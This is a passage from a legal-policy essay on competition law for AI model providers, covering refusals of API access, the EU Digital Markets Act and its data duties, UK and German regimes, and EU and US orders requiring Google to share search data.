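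Google's and OpenAI's clauses cover rival models, while Anthropic's also covers rival products. Read literally, Anthropic's clause could cover Legora's contract-review tool, because Anthropic now sells a similar tool. Anthropic has instead connected Legora to Claude for Legal, but Legora depends on Anthropic's choice not to enforce the clause literally.

### Could a customer get its access back?

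In the US, Windsurf would have had a better claim than most because Anthropic ended an existing relationship and went on selling the same models to similar customers, as in *Aspen Skiing*. But Anthropic was not a monopolist, and under *Qualcomm* a believable shortage of computing capacity would probably defeat the claim. A company that never had access would have a weaker claim than Windsurf. In *FTC v. Facebook* (2021), a federal judge held that Facebook could lawfully have a policy of withholding its developer tools from competing apps, though cutting off particular apps that already used them might be unlawful.

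*Android Auto* suits model access much better. OpenAI began selling an API to developers in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so nobody could seriously argue that it developed its models solely for its own applications. A legal-software company could therefore show that access to a leading model makes its product more attractive, without showing that access is indispensable. It would still need to establish dominance, which is hard while several providers compete, and produce evidence that the refusal could restrict competition. A mere hypothesis is not enough, as Ibáñez Colomo stresses in Chillin'Competition's *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (III)* (2025), and any doubt about the effects benefits the dominant firm.

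The effect of a refusal on competition also depends on the available substitutes. Losing Claude would hardly affect competition in legal software if Harvey could replace it with GPT or Gemini in a week, but the effect could be serious if switching took a year of testing. The Court of Justice held that a refusal can be harmful even when the excluded firms keep growing, since they might have grown faster with access. *A Landmark Judgment* argues that the ability to use another platform should carry more weight than the Court gave it. That criticism seems right for AI models, since companies like Windsurf already offer their users a choice among many of them.

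It is also unclear when a platform counts as open to third parties. Ibáñez Colomo asks whether *Bronner* would apply if an operating system was open to app developers but had never been licensed to device makers. An AI provider could make a similar distinction between companies that build applications on its model and companies that train competing models. Windsurf was in the first group when Anthropic cut off its access, while OpenAI and xAI were in the second. A court that accepted this distinction would apply the easier test to Windsurf and *Bronner* to OpenAI and xAI, which could not meet it because they have their own frontier models.

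*Android Auto* also may not cover a model that the provider has never sold. The leading laboratories hold stronger models than those they release, and a dominant provider could use its best model in its own legal product and offer outsiders only the previous one. If a court treated the unreleased model as a separate asset, *Bronner* would protect it. *Android Auto* may therefore give providers a reason to keep their models to themselves, though API sales are so valuable that few would give them up entirely.

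A provider can also keep selling access to its model, but at a price too high for rivals that rely on it to compete. Suppose it charges law firms $100 per lawyer a month for its own contract tool, while a competing tool needs $120 worth of API calls to do the same work. In *TeliaSonera* (2011) the Court of Justice held that such a margin squeeze can be abusive even if the input is not indispensable. In *linkLine* (2009) the US Supreme Court held that a margin squeeze does not break antitrust law if the firm has no antitrust duty to supply the input.

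### WhatsApp and the speed of interim measures

The European Commission has already applied this reasoning to AI, in a case about access to users rather than to a model. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced it would ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on the service. In March Meta let the others back for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee high enough to have the same effect as the ban.

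The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) announced on 9 June that Meta had to restore free access within five working days. The Commission found that Meta was, at first sight, dominant in consumer messaging and had refused access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", which is close to the wording of *Android Auto*. Interim measures require only this provisional finding and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

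The order came six months after the Commission opened its investigation and less than five months after the ban took effect, whereas the Google shopping case took seven years to produce a fine. It was only the second such order under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The Commission had issued an earlier order in the *IMS Health* dispute in 2001, but the EU courts suspended it and the Commission later withdrew it. Italy's competition authority acted even faster than the Commission did against Meta. It extended an existing case to Meta's new terms on 25 November 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, and ordered Meta to suspend them in December.

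Meta objects that large companies such as OpenAI now get for free a product that other European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It appealed to the General Court in August (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). The Commission's full decision, published on 20 October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation continues, and the order can last until June 2029.

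Similar measures against a model provider would be harder to obtain. WhatsApp's position in messaging has been stable for years, while leadership in AI models has changed repeatedly. The Commission could also tell Meta to go back to its old terms, as Ribera (2026) pointed out in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. A similar order would work for a customer that a provider had cut off, but not for one it had never supplied. Free access would make no sense either, because every request to a model uses costly computing power.

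Even six months may be too long to wait for an order. Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf six weeks after the cut-off became public. An authority acting as quickly as the Italian one might have issued an order in time, but the Commission would have been too slow.

### A rule against discrimination

Ramzanali and Rajan would avoid the problem of dominance with a neutrality rule modelled on American telecommunications law, which has long limited how phone companies may discriminate among customers. A provider that sells model access could not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among similarly situated customers in price, speed, access or quality of service, and its own applications would count as customers. It could still charge more for faster service if it offered everyone the same choice.

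Their draft statute would also ban less visible forms of favouritism, such as giving scarce computing capacity first to companies in which the provider has invested. In legal software, OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which gives OpenAI a reason to prefer Harvey to Legora. Under the draft, providers could not charge fees for switching models or use an application's non-public business information to compete with it. They would also have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

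The main argument for the rule is that it would apply before anyone proved monopoly power. Ramzanali and Rajan think a provider can do lasting damage during a short lead, such as the months after it releases a much better model. They prefer an act of Congress to lawsuits against one provider at a time or to new FTC rules, which could be challenged in court.

The rule as drafted has drawbacks. It has no size threshold, so a newcomer with a handful of customers would have the same duties as Anthropic. Its ban on bundling a model with products that the model does not require could catch an ordinary subscription that includes a chatbot and a coding tool. The security exception seems to contain a drafting error. Ramzanali and Rajan want providers to be free to act against fraud and security risks, but the text provides only that the statute does not *require* them to protect against malicious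 activity. A provider that suspended a suspicious account would have to rely on the general word "unreasonable" to defend the suspension.

Ramzanali and Rajan believe that the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic would answer that a company about to belong to OpenAI is not in the same situation as an independent one. The cut-offs of OpenAI and xAI raise the further problem of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A provider that had to sell to a competitor planning to distill its model would have less reason to build a better one. The draft does not mention distillation. Congress could address it by letting providers forbid customers to train competing models, as Google and OpenAI already do, while barring providers from refusing a customer because its application competes with theirs.

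## Does the EU Digital Markets Act reach model providers?

Ramzanali and Rajan want a rule that applies before anyone has proved market power. The EU adopted such a rule for the largest digital platforms in 2022, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It imposes fixed duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, and several of these duties concern customers' data. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are gatekeepers, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Some of the gatekeepers' designated services contain or supply AI models, so the DMA covers some uses of a model but not others that look almost identical to the customer.

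### How the Commission designates a gatekeeper

The duties attach to particular services, so designation starts from a closed list. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) names ten types of core platform service. Cloud computing, virtual assistants and search engines come closest to what model providers sell. The others are operating systems, browsers, social networks, messaging, video sharing, online advertising and online intermediation (such as marketplaces and app stores). A company that provides one of these becomes a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions, which the DMA presumes from its size:

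| Condition | The DMA presumes it if |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | Its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the service in at least three member states |
| The service is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | It had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
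| The company's position is entrenched and durable, or soon will be | The service reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company that passes all the thresholds must notify the European Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the duties begin six months later. The company can argue that its service is not a gateway despite passing the thresholds. Apple, for example, told the Commission in November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had passed the thresholds but did not qualify as gateways, and the Commission designated neither. By April 2026 the Commission had received 15 such arguments and accepted seven outright, according to a staff paper it published with its review of the law.

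The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after a market investigation. It weighs factors such as network effects, data advantages, how hard it is for users to switch, and the company's presence in connected markets. It used this route in 2024 for iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. If a company doesn't yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will, the Commission can impose only some of the duties. It had not used this option by April 2026, though the option seems well suited to a fast-growing AI company.

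### Why a model sold through an API is not on the list

The EU adopted the DMA two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of its ten categories of core platform service mentions AI models. When a legal-software company sends a contract to a provider's API and gets back text, the provider is not acting as a search engine, online marketplace or social network. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at far more than the DMA's €75 billion threshold, but a company that offers no core platform service cannot be a gatekeeper.

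The DMA is also written for platforms that connect business users with end users. Business users use the service to provide goods or services to end users, and everyone else who uses it, including companies, is an end user. A legal-software company that builds on Claude is a business user, and the law firms that use its product are arguably end users of Claude. But a law firm that uses Claude for its own drafting is probably an end user, because its clients don't use the model. A provider therefore looks less like a gateway as its customers make more internal use of its model.

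### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, though under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and risks to the public. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that retrieves, combines and presents information. The decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the decision does not extend to ChatGPT's conversational function.

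OpenAI must assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Slaughter and May expects the deadline for compliance to be January 2027. None of these duties would stop OpenAI from using a legal-software company's data to compete with that company.

Some press reports in July 2026 confused the DMA with the Digital Services Act (DSA). Bonini (2026), in *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU’s sights*, wrote that the Commission might make ChatGPT a gatekeeper under the DMA. On the same day Stan (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules*, correctly named the DSA. The mistake is understandable, since both laws have a threshold of 45 million monthly users. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists all 23 services then designated under the DMA, which belonged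 to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. ChatGPT was not among them, and the only later additions appear to be two cloud services designated in December.

The DSA decision could still make a DMA designation easier, because the two laws define a search engine in nearly the same words. ChatGPT has more than three times the required number of end users. But OpenAI opened ChatGPT search to the public only in late 2024, so it probably cannot meet the user threshold for three full financial years before the end of 2027. To act sooner, the Commission would need a market investigation. Designation as a search engine would also not cover OpenAI's API, which receives most of the legal-software company's data.

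### Chatbots as virtual assistants

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Its drafters had Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri in mind. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an article by the law firm Hausfeld, concludes that the definition could also cover ChatGPT and Claude. Critics it cites disagree because, they say, a chatbot mainly answers questions itself and does not pass users on to other services.

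That objection was more convincing in 2024, when the critics made it, than it is now. Claude for Legal connects lawyers to Legora's contract tools, and agents routinely work inside other companies' software. An assistant that opens Legora at a lawyer's request clearly provides access to another service. The bare API fits the definition less well, because a model's output can include a tool call, but the customer's own program decides whether to run it.

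By April 2026, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that passed the thresholds, even though Alexa and Siri have existed for more than a decade. The DMA counts developers who offer something through an assistant as its business users. ChatGPT and Claude may therefore have many millions of users and still remain below the thresholds until enough European developers build services for them.

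### Models rented through a cloud company

A model API has more in common with cloud computing. EU law defines a cloud service as one that gives access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and a model provider's customers share its machines and use as much capacity as they need. But reading the definition this way would bring almost all online software into the category. Many respondents to the Commission's consultation asked it to add AI services and office software as new categories, so they evidently doubted that the cloud category was that broad.

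For years the DMA did not apply to the largest cloud companies. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that these companies sell mostly through enterprise contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. In 2023 they all told the Commission that they were below the DMA's thresholds. A model provider could argue that it is below them too, since a lawyer who uses Harvey may have no account with the company whose model Harvey runs on.

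The Commission solved the problem with market investigations, opening one into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and another into Microsoft Azure in November 2025. It designated both on 8 December 2026. Its reasons, given in the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, are that the two are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades, that their proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave, and that their large investments in AI strengthen this position. Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google Cloud. By Kirkwood's figures, Google Cloud has about 14% of the world market, against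 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure.

These decisions create an odd boundary, because the same model may be inside or outside the DMA depending on who rents it out.

| How a business uses the model | Gatekeeper with duties under the DMA |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's own API | None |
| The ChatGPT or Claude app | None |
| Claude on AWS, or GPT on Azure | Amazon or Microsoft from June 2027, if the designation extends to the models they host |
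| Gemini on Google Cloud | None, because Google is not a gatekeeper for cloud computing |
| AI answers in Google Search | Google |

In the third row, the duties would fall on the cloud company, not on Anthropic or OpenAI. The two model makers may even benefit, and the DMA may well protect Anthropic before it places any duties on the company. Anthropic runs its models on AWS, and Amazon sells competing models of its own. The duties would bar Amazon from using Anthropic's private data to compete with it, which would address the danger that FTC staff described in their 2025 report on AI partnerships.

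The Commission would find it harder to designate Anthropic the same way. AWS has led its market since the 2000s, while Anthropic's lead in business spending is recent and other surveys contradict it. Designation is also slow. The cloud cases took almost 13 months, and the companies then had six more months to comply. If the Commission opened an investigation into a model provider in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, the duties would start in the summer of 2028.

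The Commission is still conducting a third cloud investigation, also opened in November 2025, into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. It aims to report by May 2027. The conclusions could matter for model providers because they, too, sell computing power to businesses under negotiated contracts.

### Models built into designated services

When a gatekeeper adds a model to a designated service, the DMA's duties apply to the whole service. *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that a 2024 Commission policy brief took this position. The AI answers in Google Search must therefore comply with the DMA. Microsoft has let Windows users reassign the Copilot key to another AI service. Google is the only one of the three leading model providers with direct duties under the DMA. It has them because it owns a search engine, a browser and a phone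 operating system, and its smaller share of business spending on models does not affect them.

Even where the DMA clearly applies, the Commission has sometimes preferred ordinary competition law. It opened its cases on Google's use of publishers' content and on Meta's WhatsApp ban under Article 102, although both companies were already gatekeepers for the services concerned. Hausfeld quotes the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, as saying that parts of the Google case "could have worked" under the DMA but that antitrust law was "much more effective". The DMA's fixed list of duties speeds up enforcement against the practices it covers but is of little use against others.

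### The 2026 review

The Commission had to review the DMA by May 2026, and AI and cloud computing were the most prominent subjects in the public consultation. Many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly. Others wanted a new category for AI models and chatbots, including some who wanted to make gatekeepers hand over chat histories and model parameters. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers, thought competition in AI was strong and new rules would be premature.

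The Commission left the DMA unchanged. In its April report, it found the law "fit for purpose" and promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. According to its *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, an AI service is either part of an already designated service or a distinct service that might need its own designation. The staff paper also keeps open an investigation into whether to add AI to the list. Adding a category would require the European Parliament and the member states to amend the law, which could take years.

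Respondents also criticised the three-year threshold as too slow for AI, where an unknown company can become indispensable sooner than that. The Commission kept it because it can open a market investigation when the threshold gives the wrong result. The cloud cases show that this works, but the pace is better suited to cloud computing, where the leaders have not changed in twenty years, than to AI.

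Scholars disagree about whether adding AI as a new category of core platform service would help. Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and her co-authors think it necessary, according to Kirkwood, because companies such as OpenAI otherwise escape the law. They also note that gatekeepers may not force users of one core platform service to sign up for another, but this ban does not cover AI services while AI is not a listed category. Alba Ribera Martínez, a competition law scholar, would rather apply the existing categories. She argues that most of the duties do not suit standalone AI services and that a provider will have trained its model before any designation takes effect. Gatekeepers might also withhold features from Europeans.

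Her point about timing is right for the first model but weaker for later ones, since providers train new models every few months. She also mainly criticizes the rules on personal data, but the rule on business users' data would suit model providers fairly well.

### What the data duties would require

Article 6(2) would change the case of the provider that copied a legal-software company's contract-review tool if the Commission designated that provider as a gatekeeper for a service that included its API. A gatekeeper may not use non-public data from business users or their customers when competing with those business users. The ban includes aggregated data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from their activity, so it would cover request volumes and failure rates. The Commission would not have to prove that the provider was dominant or that the company lost its clients because of the data,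 which were the two weakest points in the case under Article 102. The Commission could fine the provider up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 6(2) also contains no exception for consent, so it goes further than any opt-in rule. Even if a legal-software company opted in to training, the provider could not use its data to compete with it. It is less clear what counts as using data "in competition". On a literal reading, a provider breaches the article if it trains its general model on many companies' corrections and then sells a legal product that runs on that model. The provider would answer that it improved the model for everyone. The Commission's staff paper states only that the ban may apply to AI services if a gatekeeper relies on business users' private data to compete with them in providing those services.

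Gatekeepers comply with the ban in Article 6(2) largely out of public view, by restricting access to data, training employees and checking data flows. Lawyers at one gatekeeper inspect a random sample of internal data requests every week. Amazon must already apply the ban to its marketplace, where its 2022 commitments impose a similar one, and must extend it to its cloud business by June 2027. But the ban protects only business users. A law firm that asks Claude to review its own contracts is probably an end user, so Article 6(2) would not stop the provider from learning the firm's methods and selling legal services to the firm's clients.

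Article 6(10) gives business users free, continuous access to the data that they and their end users generate on the service. A legal-software company could ask the provider for its own error rates, or for records of where its users had to repeat a request. That would remove some of the provider's informational advantage, since both would know where the product fails. Apple has created more than 50 new reports for app developers under this rule, on topics such as crashes and refunds. The company would get records containing personal data only if the end users opted in, and it would get no data about its competitors.

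Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services, or using personal data from one in another, without the user's consent. If OpenAI were a gatekeeper for ChatGPT, it would need consent to use a person's chats in a separate shopping or health service. The rule would do little to protect a legal-software company's know-how, most of which is not personal data.

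For the existing gatekeepers, the main question under Article 5(2) is AI training. Google and Meta hold large amounts of personal data from search, video and social networks, and they could use it to build models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The Commission has been discussing with gatekeepers how the rule applies to training and to grounding (supplying a model with retrieved information when it answers). At public workshops in 2025, gatekeepers pointed to the opt-outs they offer, according to Kirkwood. Meta argued that it had removed personal data from its training material or made it anonymous. An opt-out seems inadequate where Article 5(2) applies, because consent under EU data protection law requires a positive act. The anonymisation argument is better, if Meta can show that nobody could reidentify the users. The Commission has not announced a decision on either argument.

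Requiring users to opt in, rather than letting them opt out, could make a large difference. When gatekeepers have to ask permission to combine data, more than 45% of users refuse at some companies, and up to 90% refuse on some consent screens. These figures come from services such as social networks, and users might respond differently to requests about AI training. If they refused at similar rates, a rule requiring consent would remove much of the personal data that gives Google and Meta an advantage over newer model makers.

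Article 6(9) lets end users, including companies, export their data free of charge and in real time, or authorise another firm to collect it. The law firm could have its chats, files and corrections sent directly to a second provider. Take-up has been modest so far. Thousands of people have used the tools that gatekeepers offer, and about 40 outside companies have connected to them.

Under Article 6(6), a gatekeeper may not restrict users from switching between the applications and services they reach through its platform. Amazon could not obstruct an AWS customer who wanted to replace one of Amazon's models with Claude. If the Claude app were designated, Anthropic could not block a lawyer from choosing Legora's contract tool over its own. But a gatekeeper may still improve its own product and offer it prominently, so Anthropic could show its tool first.

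None of these duties would have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut it off. The DMA's requirement of fair conditions of access for business users applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks. It doesn't cover virtual assistants or cloud services, so even a designated model provider could refuse a customer without breaching it.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is not limited to a fixed list of services. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in any digital activity where it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, provided its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA could therefore investigate the sale of AI models through APIs without new legislation, and would normally have nine months to decide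 whether to give a company this status. If it did, it could then write rules for that company, which may include a ban on using data unfairly.

The CMA has so far approached AI through search. In October 2025 it gave Google strategic market status in general search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, but left out the Gemini assistant for now. In June 2026 it used this regime to order Google to let publishers opt out of AI features. The CMA would find it harder to designate a model provider, because it must look at least five years ahead when it assesses market power, and few people would confidently predict who will lead in AI in 2031.

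Section 19a of Germany's competition act, added in 2021, lets the Bundeskartellamt prohibit specific practices by a company it has first declared to have "paramount significance for competition across markets". By the end of 2024 it had named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The DMA allows Germany to apply such rules to companies that are not gatekeepers, so the Bundeskartellamt could in principle act against OpenAI or Anthropic while the Commission is still debating what counts as a virtual assistant.

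Section 19a can be used to stop a company from processing other businesses' competitively relevant data for purposes beyond serving them, unless it gives them sufficient choice. That could cover a provider that uses API customers' failure rates to plan its own products, and the provider would have to justify the practice if it objected to a ban. Unlike Article 6(2) of the DMA, the rule would also protect a law firm that uses the model only for its own work. But Section 19a applies only to companies with substantial activity in networks or in markets that bring different groups of users together. A provider that only sells model access hardly fits that description. OpenAI fits it better since it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries in 2026.

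## What happens when a dominant firm must share data with rivals?

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to share its search data with competing search engines. The data covers what people type, which results they see and in what order, and what they click. The gatekeeper must anonymise personal data and charge a fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory price. Google is the only company with this duty, and it has disagreed with the European Commission since 2023 about what the duty involves.

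Rivals mostly lack data about unusual searches, and Klein and colleagues found that extra data helps most with those searches. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, quotes figures from the American case against Google. Of 3.7 million different phrases people typed into Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4% only on Bing.

### Google's first programme

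Google began offering the data in March 2024, one day before the duty took effect. According to PPC Land's account of the Commission's 2026 decision, a licensee could download about 30 billion rows of queries, countries, devices, results, average positions, views and clicks each quarter. The information was on average four and a half months old when it arrived.

Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It also withheld or blurred the figures for results that fewer than five signed-in users had viewed. These rules removed 90 to 100% of unique queries but only 30 to 40% of all searches, because popular queries repeat often. Competitors would have received plenty of data about common searches, which they could already handle, but almost none about the rare searches they had trouble with.

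The data cost about €1.6 million to €9.9 million for one full quarter, depending on the buyer's revenue. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample. Rival search engines had shown strong interest in the data, so the Commission blamed the terms of the offer for the low uptake.

### Who can get the data now, and for what

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a binding decision on how Google must comply. It did not find that Google had broken the law, and it imposed no fine. The Commission's question-and-answer document, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, explains which companies qualify to receive the data. A company must offer a search engine in the EU with at least 50,000 monthly users there. It must have done so for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. Google can refuse companies under EU sanctions and companies controlled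 by a country that poses a serious security or data protection risk.

AI chatbots that search the web also qualify. Google had argued that they were virtual assistants rather than search engines. The Commission replied that such a chatbot combines a language model, which writes the answer, with a search component, which finds and ranks current web pages as any search engine does. The Commission worries that Google's search data gives Gemini an advantage over ChatGPT and Claude in finding information.

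The new dataset is much richer than the old one. Google must anonymise and share the data it collects to improve its own search engine. Recipients will see each query, the results on the page and their positions, the order of clicks, and how long users spent on a result. The data covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the Commission postponed a decision on Gemini. Google must send the data in daily batches, no sooner than seven days after the search.

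Recipients may use the data only to improve search. OpenAI could use it to help ChatGPT find better pages, but not to train the general-purpose model that writes the answers. The Commission wants recipients to build their own search technology, so they may not systematically copy Google's results, and each may receive the data for at most five years. Google must keep offering the data to new recipients for as long as its search engine remains designated.

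Larger rivals will probably benefit first. According to Rijo, Bing and DuckDuckGo already have the systems to use the data, while the smaller European search engines Ecosia and Qwant would have to build them.

### Hiding the person who searched

Google's old filter tested whole queries. Under the Commission's filter, Google must split each query into words and recognisable items such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and keep the query if more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each part over 13 months. "Leaking boiler plumber Kiel" can stay in the dataset even if only one person ever typed it, because many people have used each of the words. This filter removes 10 to 20% of unique queries. Google must also drop about the longest 5% of queries in each language.

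Before it filters the queries, Google must remove account names, IP addresses and the exact time of each search. After filtering, it must place every user in a group of at least 1,000 people who searched that day with the same location, language and type of device. If a region has too few such users, Google gives only the country, and if the country has too few, it drops the record. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000. Google may link up to three related queries from one person so that recipients can learn how people rephrase a search.

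Contracts address the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data, must delete it after 13 months, and must not try to identify anyone. They must pass an independent audit before receiving any data, another within six months, and one every year after that.

### Google's objections

Google's best-known objection is that its security team defeated the privacy protections in the draft rules in less than two hours, linking some queries to named people. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* considered this plausible on the technical evidence. The Commission replied that Google had tested the rules for at least two months, with 10 to 15 engineers and none of the safeguards that recipients must have. It added that Google had picked its examples and had not shown that an attacker could find a chosen person, identify who wrote randomly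 chosen queries, or identify people in large numbers. After the draft, the Commission raised the minimum group size to 1,000.

The Commission's own tests are reassuring but limited. Its experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person, since someone's searches taken together can reveal who they are. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs that replaced each user's name with a number, and people still identified some users from their searches. In the Commission's test, attempts to link moderately similar queries within a group of 1,000 succeeded as little as 10% of the time. For very similar queries in a group of 5,000, the experts first reported a success rate of 20%, but Google pointed out that the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called the mistake a clerical error that did not affect its conclusions.

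Google also argues that contracts cannot make identifiable data anonymous, and that nobody could reliably detect a recipient that broke its contract. The Commission replies that technical measures must first reduce the risk of identification to a low level, after which contracts and audits can make it insignificant. This position follows draft guidelines that the Commission is writing with the European Data Protection Board. It also distinguishes the person who searches from the people they search for. Google must hide the identity of a fan who looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, for example, but need not remove Mbappé's name. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* found that most queries containing names concerned public figures, which supports this distinction.

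*A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, points out that users neither request nor approve this sharing, whereas they start the transfer themselves when they use a right to data portability. If anonymisation works, it answers the legal part of that complaint, but some people may still object to Google selling a record of their searches.

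The Commission seems right that the risk to an average user is small, though Google's examples suggest that a few people could be identified. Independent tests of the finished dataset would be more persuasive than either side's figures, since both sides have an interest in the outcome. DuckDuckGo wants the data, and Google contacted more than 60 organisations during the public consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

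### Paying for the cost or for the value

Google wanted a price that reflected the data's value. It estimated that value in several ways, and the highest estimates reached $20 to 25 billion. The Commission based the price on cost instead. Google may charge for preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital it uses for this, capped at its own cost of capital. It may not charge for building its search engine or for collecting data it would have collected anyway.

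The International Center for Law & Economics objects in *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) that a fair price for search data is inherently uncertain because the data has high fixed costs and low marginal costs. A price based only on the cost of sharing contributes nothing to those fixed costs, but Google already recovers them from advertising. Google's own estimates also show that the value of the data gives little guidance on price. Google may add a margin if it proves that its own use of the data cannot cover the cost of collecting it. It may also charge very large recipients more, which could affect OpenAI, but small and medium-sized companies never pay the extra margin.

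Google itself reports the costs and the effects of its filters. Aurélien Mähl, who handles public policy for DuckDuckGo, told a podcast that recipients face strict outside audits while Google faces none, and that the duty "lives and dies on enforcement". The Commission can audit Google's costs, but it would have to do so regularly to keep the price accurate.

### What has happened since July

Google has started to carry out the order while fighting it in court. Southern reported in *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe* (2026) that Google had published the eligibility rules, samples and key dates by 1 September. Google promised licence agreements from 17 September. Under the Commission's timetable, it had to finish the dataset by November and must set the price by January 2027, when sharing begins.

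On 29 September Google said it had appealed, arguing that the order would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). The case is before the EU's General Court (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google also asked the court for a suspension (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling...*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request. If it refuses, rivals could receive data while the appeal continues, though it is not yet known whether the data will win them any users.

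### The American order

The US reached a similar remedy through ordinary antitrust law. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, mainly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. In September 2025 he ordered remedies that will last six years.

Google must share data with "qualified competitors", which have to show that they plan to compete in search, can protect the data and pose no risk to national security. AI companies can qualify. Recipients get a one-off copy of some information about Google's index of web pages and some of the data it collects from users. The user data includes records of queries and how people responded to the results. Google must provide it at marginal cost. It must also let qualified competitors show its search results and ads while they build their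 own systems.

Mehta refused the government's most far-reaching requests. Google did not have to sell its browser, Chrome, and could go on paying to be the default search engine. He also left advertising data out of the sharing order. The order gives rivals part of Google's index, which the EU decision doesn't, but less continuous information about how people search. In *Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility*, Jerome (2026), speaking on behalf of Paul Francis of the Max Planck Institute and Andreas Dewes of DuckDuckGo, noted that the two orders raise similar privacy problems because both involve the text of people's queries.

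Google and the government have both appealed. Google denies that it broke the law (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)), while the government wants to stop Google's payments to Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). They jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

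In May 2026 Judge Mehta refused to pause the order requiring Google to share search data, because the details were too unsettled to show what harm it would do (MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive data (Perlman, 2026, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*). The government had filed its case in October 2020. In autumn 2026 the parties were still arguing about what the order required, and Google accused the government of going beyond it (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

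### A similar order for a model provider

Article 6(11) would apply to OpenAI if the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DMA. OpenAI would then have to share data about ChatGPT searches with other search engines, possibly including Google. The duty would not cover the contracts and corrections that businesses send through its API. To reach those, lawmakers would need a new rule, or a court would have to order sharing as a remedy for unlawful conduct. Either would have to settle at least these points:

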